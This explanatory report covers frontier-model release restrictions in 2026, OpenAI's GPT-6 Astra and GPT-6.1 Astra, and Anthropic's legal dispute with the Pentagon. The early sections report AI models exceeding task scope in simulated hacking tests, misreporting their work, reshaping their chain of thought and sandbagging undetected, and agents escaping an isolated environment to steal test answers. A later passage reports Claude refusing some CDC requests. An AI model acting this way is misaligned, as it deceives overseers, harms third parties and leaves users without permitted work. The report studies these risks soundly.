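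OpenAI's precautions also had downsides. It paused training for two weeks, and in August it said a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments. It also monitors every Astra session that uses tools, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says this takes a significant amount of computing power. It warned customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

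On 5 November OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers access to a stronger hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA reports that the company's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They had also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. TechCrunch reported that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 a flaw. At that price defenders could check a lot of neglected software, but a criminal group could also afford to do so. Early access helps defenders only if the flaws are patched before attackers can exploit them, and reports differ on how much had been patched. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop reported that the owners had patched all the flaws, whereas CNA said Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes.

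#### Was the rest of Astra safe to release?

Restricting the hacking functions protects against customers who want to misuse Astra. It offers less protection against Astra itself exceeding its instructions, and the evidence on that danger is mixed.

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published less favourable results. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the institute gave Astra simulated hacking assignments to test whether it would attack third parties outside the assignment. Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared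 with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra used invented identities to approach simulated developers. It often noted the limits of the task in its reasoning before exceeding them.

These tests ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, according to The Next Web, so they do not show how often a customer would see such behaviour. The attacks also became much rarer when the researchers told Astra that anything not listed was off limits. But the institute found that Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas in OpenAI's own test with planted targets, Astra had behaved perfectly and Sol badly. A developer that relies on its own tests to decide what to hold back can easily miss bad behaviour in situations it did not think to test.

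Astra is also harder to monitor. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI tested whether models could alter this reasoning on request. For medium-length reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When testers told Astra to underperform without being noticed, it escaped detection. OpenAI says it saw evasion mostly when testers had asked for it, and found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Still, the company released a model that its monitors could read less well than the last one, and accepted the extra risk because the model's behaviour seemed better.

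### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the company has to strike a balance between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". Customers have little use for an agent that gives up at the first obstacle, but one that never gives up may look for ways around its restrictions. Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which customers would have noticed and liked, but it was worse at keeping to what users had authorised and at telling them what it had done.

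The company did not give anyone outside access to the model. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the value of the improvement. ITPro notes that reviewers had criticised Astra and that the update would no longer arrive to fix its flaws.

It is hard to judge how dangerous GPT-6.1 Astra was. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected the views of several academics on 29 September. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker's refusal to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate it. He also said OpenAI's published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said the company had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. The public knows what kind of fault OpenAI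 found but has no failure rate to compare with Astra's.

Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. If OpenAI releases a later version, better scores on the same two evaluations would be weak evidence that it had fixed the fault. Good results on new tests, preferably written by someone outside OpenAI, would be stronger evidence. On 18 November OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time.

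### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei published an essay that disclosed two delays. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. It had also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous body of text. Since that model does not exist yet, the pause on releases presumably applies to models Anthropic has already trained.

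Anthropic's pause does not cover Fable 5.2, which had already been on general sale for three weeks. Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5.2 to the general public, so there was no general release to pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions recent updates to the Fable and Mythos lines alongside the pause, and Tech Trenches says the hold applies to "some newer models". Most likely, Anthropic has trained models more recent than the 5.2 pair and is keeping those from the public while it improves its misuse filters.

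The evidence of danger is less specific in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay did not follow a security incident or a credible concern about one. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It is moving technical staff to that work and setting up new computing systems. It had reason to expect dangers to arrive faster than before. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

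Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival and roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. If METR is right about the doubling, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did last year. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October. Anthropic says it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied by January.

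### Can a model be dangerous without being released?

On 24 November Axios published a report on discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen people familiar with them. According to Daily Sabah's summary, people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to keep training new ones. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

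They had two main worries. The first was that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, which can teach them to cheat and get round restrictions. The second was that the most advanced internal models conceal their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them. In some tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

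The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI's own figures on Astra's control over its reasoning, published before the Axios report, support the second worry. Neither company denied the concerns outright. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

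In July, agents running partly on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. OpenAI took days to discover the breach, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

OpenAI's public products had better protections at the time, which the company believes in hindsight would have prevented the incident. Its testers had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it also makes the model more dangerous during the test. In that one respect, the withheld model posed a greater risk than a released one.

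Holding a model back leaves other risks. Someone could steal its weights, and its developers can use it to build a successor before they understand the current model well. Anthropic has started to address the second risk by waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

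Since July, besides cutting its training systems off from the internet, OpenAI has had its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find the weak points first. It has also required models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees may use them.

Releasing a model is still riskier than holding it back. Developers keep using a model internally after they start selling it, so release adds the risk of customer misuse to the risks that already exist inside the company. But if a model is too deceptive for customers, the company's own staff also need protection from it, and so does anyone whose systems it could reach.

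If developers kept models secret permanently, outsiders would also miss the benefits. Axios reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise under consideration, in which companies would offer such models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. That would resemble the Mythos arrangement, with access limited by type of task.

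### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Tech Trenches' author says he has been hearing the same sales pitch since 2019. If he is right that these warnings are marketing, we would expect developers to prefer restrictions that require little sacrifice and that nobody else can check.

| Case | What it cost the developer | What an outsider can check |
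|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Part of a lead of several months | The release dates, though not when the model was ready |
| GPT-6 Astra | Paused training, extra computing, interrupted customers | The interruptions; the rest is OpenAI's account |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | An improved product planned for October | That the product did not appear |
| Anthropic's November delays | At least six weeks of training and the sales of any finished models | A disclosure in the company's share prospectus |

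GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to explain as marketing. OpenAI sells agents that businesses are supposed to trust with their files and accounts, and it told those businesses that its newest agent had exceeded its authority and misreported its work. The announcement may have helped OpenAI with politicians that week, but it also gave customers a reason to hesitate over the models already on sale.

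The November delays look more like marketing. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products while it talked about restraint: Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the company went public. Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay a month before Amodei presented it as an example for the industry. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it told investors that it had put off pretraining a model "for more than a month". It listed the delay among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow the company down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

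The prospectus is nonetheless the best evidence that the delay is real, because a company that misleads investors in one can face legal action. Even Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic did move something. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says openly that the company hopes to gain from behaving responsibly. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. On this view, good publicity helps caution spread, and a restriction can be both sincere and useful to the company.

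Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, to $106.45. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth about $200 billion, far more than six weeks' delay could plausibly have cost. The announcement might therefore seem to have paid for itself many times over.

That is doubtful because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. Tech Trenches puts the rise that morning at about 7 per cent, so more than half of the day's gain came later, as the deadline for those purchases approached. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the training delay. The shares were also recovering from a decline, having fallen below their offer price for the first time on 24 November, the day of the Axios report. Neither movement is strong evidence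 of what investors think of safety.

The rise shows that investors don't punish every company that slows down. They may even value caution, since an accident like the one in July could bring lawsuits or a government shutdown. If so, a developer with good reason to hold a model back would lose less by doing it. But everyone else would also learn less from the decision, because a company that only wanted praise could hold a model back without losing much.

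## What happened when developers refused a customer's terms?

Technology companies refused some customers and uses long before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Google had been helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. After thousands of employees signed a protest letter, the company said in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. By May 2026 it was one of eight companies whose AI the Pentagon had agreed to use on classified systems, as Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress.

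In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software, Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition service for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police until Congress regulated it. Amazon made its ban indefinite in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft extended its ban to the OpenAI models it hosts. In 2023, IBM agreed to supply the British government with a biometrics platform that included facial matching, and said this was consistent with its 2020 promise. US police forces kept using facial recognition from specialist firms such as Clearview AI.

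In September 2025 Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, from some of its cloud storage and AI services, after The Guardian reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could enforce its decision because the services ran on its own machines, but according to The Guardian, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military.

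In 2026 the Pentagon tried to stop others from doing business with the company that had refused its terms, which no customer in these other cases did.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other AI companies each won an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's was to run for two years. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

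Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave commercial customers. Its rules for the Pentagon allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might well have learned of a violation from the press, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

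In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which would also cover the department's contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every department contract to buy AI. After that, his negotiators had little room to make an exception for Anthropic.

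Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Lin describes their correspondence as consistently respectful. The public argument was sharper. Amodei called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" in a long essay in January, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

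Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

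At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as bookkeeping.

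Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

### Anthropic's two arguments

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) cites reliability as its reason for excluding autonomous weapons and fundamental rights as its reason for excluding mass surveillance.

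The reliability argument rests on a developer knowing its models better than its customers do. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and where they fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. A helicopter manufacturer makes the same kind of claim when it refuses to certify its aircraft for a certain load. Others can test the developer's claim, and it should no longer apply once the models improve.

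But the Pentagon also tests models before using them, and has long experience deciding how much failure it can tolerate in a weapon. A supplier could tell the department what it knows and leave the decision to commanders. Anthropic was unwilling to do so because a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians who had no part in the decision.

The rights argument would hold even if Claude worked perfectly. Amodei gives the example of US agencies, which can buy commercial records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record reveals little, and until recently no agency had enough analysts to combine the records of a whole population. A model could assemble them into a detailed picture of every person's life. Amodei argues that where this is still legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

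Anthropic has no special expertise here. Amodei concedes that some of the surveillance he wants to exclude may be lawful, so he was asking the Pentagon to accept a contractual limit that Congress had not imposed. Voters who disagree with him cannot vote him out. But a company doesn't normally have to sell its product for every purpose the law allows, and the Pentagon had been buying Claude with this exclusion in place.

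The two arguments overlap a little, because Anthropic also told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a worry about reliability.

### The Pentagon's case

The government's most basic objection is about who decides. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. That argument does not depend on who is president. If a different supplier refused to let the military use its software to defend a particular ally, many people who admire Anthropic's stand would object to a private company making that choice.

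Anthropic replies that it never objected to a particular operation and had only asked for two exclusions, which the Pentagon would know about in advance. But Michael later testified that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. Anthropic was apparently offering some flexibility, though a commander could easily hear this as having to ask a company's permission in the middle of an attack. *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) reports that one exchange between the two sides concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can reach their targets in about half an hour.

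The department also argued that the law already sets limits. Ford reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. An "any lawful use" clause would leave the Constitution, the statutes and the courts in place. If the law is too weak, Congress can change it for every supplier at once, whereas limits written by individual companies would vary between contracts.

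If the Pentagon had no interest in either use, Anthropic's exclusions should have restricted it little, and Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, they never affected a mission. But Anthropic would also have had less to fear from the Pentagon's clause than it claimed. The actual disagreement was about unclear cases. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, but collecting the purchased data in Amodei's example may be legal, and Amodei would still consider it mass surveillance. The Pentagon's clause would let government lawyers decide what the department could do with that data, while Anthropic's would have given the company grounds to object. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the dispute showed that Congress needed to pass binding rules.

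The third argument is that a supplier's restrictions could cause its model to fail troops during an operation. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if it felt its limits had been crossed. The government has since abandoned this claim because Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it.

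A more plausible worry is that Anthropic could train a new version of Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the department's testers might not discover this before a soldier did. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Nobody suggested malice, but even an innocent refusal could get people killed in combat.

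Any developer's model might refuse a task unexpectedly, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models. Anthropic differed from other developers because it had declared some lawful military uses unacceptable and said that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A customer could reasonably wonder what a company with those values would train its next model to do. That concern is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop the caterer from using Claude.

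### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had issued two designations, each under a different law. It challenged one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's social media announcements, before Judge Lin in California. It challenged the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

#### The California ruling

Section 3252, the law at issue in California, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems. It applies when an "adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The government had given no concrete reason to believe that the company had interfered with military operations or planned to.

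She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers. Section 3252 lets him exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but it does not let him forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with that supplier. He must also conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the record did not show that the department had considered any. Lin had pointed out an obvious one in March, when she temporarily blocked the government's measures and wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the March decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

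Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company that claims this must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Michael's memo weakened the government's case because he had written that the risk from Anthropic grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

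The government's other actions made it hard to believe that it saw Anthropic as a saboteur. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

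The government answered that it would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. It also pointed out that it had kept negotiating after the company's public statements, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted revenge for them. Lin thought the government had pursued a deal in private while making an example of Anthropic in public.

Part of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement, but that was also the deadline Hegseth had set before the statement. The timing therefore fits a contract dispute just as well. The memo is better evidence because an official cited Anthropic's dealings with the press in it as a reason for the decision.

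Lin also held that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic could have explained at a hearing that it could not disable Claude remotely, which might have made a difference. She rejected one of the company's claims, about the separation of powers, and ruled in favour of some agencies that had taken no part or had acted only provisionally. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

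#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). In April, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation during the case, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. In their order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted Hegseth's decision.

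On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It held that FASCSA covers a supplier that creates a risk without intending harm. Claude had refused some requests at one agency, and the majority thought it reasonable for the department to fear that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

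One court relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. Lin's order describes a milder exchange, in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. If both courts were describing the same episode, they interpreted it very differently.

FASCSA and section 3252 have similar definitions. Under FASCSA, the danger is that a person will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies malice, like the words before it. The majority disagreed and considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills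 Kramer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as section 3252, which would have made the designation unlawful.

Anthropic's reading has some merit. Every supplier that updates its software can manipulate it in the ordinary sense, so the majority's reading could cover almost the whole industry. But "extract data" does not necessarily imply malice, and FASCSA uses "manipulate" and "person" where the earlier law, section 3252, uses "subvert" and "adversary". The majority could fairly infer from those changes that Congress wanted a broader rule.

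| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2010) | FASCSA (2018) |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No; the dissenting judge said yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it responded to a failed contract negotiation |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
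| Result | Designation and the wider ban on contractors struck down | Designation upheld |

Both rulings can be right under the statutes. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had no such motive.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw no causal link. This may be partly because the two courts were judging different measures. Lin considered a president's order to every agency and a ban on all commercial dealings with defence contractors, neither of which the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. The D.C. Circuit considered a narrower decision about what the Pentagon buys, which looks more like an ordinary response to a supplier that won't agree to terms.

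That explanation is incomplete, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day in the same dispute. The courts also disagreed about urgency. The D.C. Circuit majority excused the lack of an earlier hearing partly because a war with Iran began within days, while Lin found no emergency that justified skipping one. Neither court has authority over the other, so both rulings stand for now.

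### Where matters stood in late 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026).

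Courts seldom grant requests for a rehearing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most, because one judge dissented and a court in California reached a different result. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and he presumably picked them because they fit his argument. As of 20 November the court had not announced a decision.

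Meanwhile, Anthropic has been selling more to the rest of the government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, cut off access to Claude on 27 February and restored it after Lin's temporary order in March. On 27 October, the agency and Anthropic expanded an existing agreement. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) confirms that the agreement offers a 40 per cent discount with no minimum purchase and is open to federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments. An earlier offer of Claude for $1 per user was due to expire on 31 October.

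Anthropic estimates that the agreement will save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, agencies would pay $1.5 billion for usage that lists at $2.5 billion. That $1.5 billion is more than seven times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract, but it is based on Anthropic's own estimate. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports that the GSA gave no expiry date, so it is hard to say how many years of sales the estimate covers.

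Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that the agreement does not overturn the Pentagon's designation. The agreement does make the president's February claim that the government would "not do business with them again" look out of date. The same government now excludes Anthropic from military supply chains as a security risk and offers Claude to civilian agencies at a discount. These policies are less contradictory than they sound, because a day's delay after a model refuses a request is tolerable in a tax office but not for a missile crew.

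### What the refusal cost

In its court filings, Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It expected to lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon. It also told the California court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its civilian work for the Food and Drug Administration.

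These figures are forecasts by Anthropic, the plaintiff, of what would happen if the measures lasted. Anthropic had a strong interest in a high estimate because it needed to show the courts that it faced serious harm. The measures were in full force for just under four weeks before Lin blocked them. The D.C. Circuit's ruling brings back part of the threat, since defence contractors may have to remove Claude from their military work, but most of the feared losses came from the wider ban.

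The $200 million contract was small by Anthropic's standards. Spread over two years, it was worth at most about 0.7 per cent of the company's annual revenue, which Anthropic put at $14 billion in February, projecting from current sales. By May that projection had passed $47 billion. The government cited this growth as evidence that the designation had not damaged Anthropic's reputation. Lin gave the argument little weight because her order had protected the company for most of that time.

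Refusing may even have brought in customers. Harris and Cho note that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after Trump's announcement. Some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. But Anthropic would need very many individual subscriptions to replace billions in business sales, and nobody outside the company can say how many of the new users stayed.

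The dispute also hurt companies that had taken no side in it. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and struggled to work out where their products relied on Claude. It created problems for the Pentagon too, which gave itself six months, during a war, to replace a model it used for intelligence analysis and planning.

### What the rulings leave of a supplier's freedom to refuse

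A supplier can still refuse a customer's terms. Neither court ordered Anthropic to provide Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another vendor. Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether he could have used the Act to force Anthropic to drop its exclusions, and that question remains open.

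After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that refuses a customer's terms can lose more than the contract it turned down. For example, if a software company sells the army a logistics tool built on Claude, the Pentagon can use FASCSA to exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor, even though Anthropic has no contract with the army for that tool. The software company may then have to rebuild its product around a different model. Steptoe points out that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Steptoe also questions the Pentagon's suggestion that the ban might cover work outside military contracts, which may exceed the Pentagon's legal powers.

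Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning could make a supply chain risk of a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud company that warns it will cut off service over unpaid bills. The government could answer that the judges relied on specific evidence about a technology that might fail in combat. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" has no obvious limit, and because the majority defers to the government on national security, a supplier would have trouble proving a later designation unreasonable.

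Lin's ruling offers suppliers some protection, at least while it stands. Under it, the government cannot use section 3252 against a supplier that means no harm, order every defence contractor to shun a company, or punish a company for criticising the government. The last protection helps only suppliers that have spoken publicly, because a refusal in a private email gives the government no speech to punish. But speaking publicly may also provoke the government, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that judges may still see the dispute as only a failed contract negotiation.

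A supplier's practical freedom to refuse depends on its other business. Anthropic could turn down a contract worth less than one per cent of its revenue and pay lawyers to fight in two courts at once. A small defence firm that earns most of its money from the Pentagon has the same legal right to refuse, but it could go bankrupt before a court ruled on its case.

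## How do costs borne by outsiders change the decision?

Anthropic could estimate its own losses when it turned down the Pentagon's terms. The harm a deal might do to outsiders is harder to estimate, and the developer may never have to pay for it. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore accept some deals that leave people as a whole worse off.

### Two break-even points

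Suppose a deployment earns its developer a profit but might cause a serious accident. The developer expects to pay the probability of the accident multiplied by the damages it would actually hand over. It breaks even when that equals its profit:

developer's break-even probability = profit ÷ damages it would actually pay

Society's calculation includes everyone. It counts the customers' gain, meaning what the model is worth to them beyond its price, and all of the harm, whoever suffers it. Damages drop out because they only move money from the developer to the victims:

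society's break-even probability = (profit + customers' gain) ÷ total harm

In a hypothetical deal, the developer would make a profit of $50 million and its customers would gain $30 million. An accident would do $20 billion of harm, but the developer could pay at most $1 billion before going bankrupt. The developer therefore breaks even if the probability of an accident is $50 million ÷ $1 billion, or 5 per cent, while society breaks even at $80 million ÷ $20 billion, or 0.4 per cent. If the real probability is 1 per cent, the deal has an expected gain of $40 million for the developer and an expected loss of $120 million for society.

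| | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Developer | $50 million profit − $10 million damages = $40 million gain |
| Customers | $30 million gain |
| Outsiders | $200 million harm − $10 million compensation = $190 million loss |
| Everyone together | $120 million loss |

The developer and its customers would sign. They would also sign at any probability between 0.4 and 5 per cent, although society would be better off without the deal.

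The probability in both formulas is the risk that this deployment adds. The formulas treat a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $200 million. Many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster, which would lower society's break-even point further. The formulas also require putting a price on deaths, which is contentious.

### Why the developer doesn't pay for all the harm

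The simplest reason outsiders bear some of the cost of an accident is that the developer runs out of money. A company is "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to pay what a court might order. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which examines AI legal advice, relays the economist Steven Shavell's argument that such a company will disregard any liability beyond its assets. A developer with $1 billion in assets would lose the same amount whether an accident did $2 billion of harm or $20 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one.

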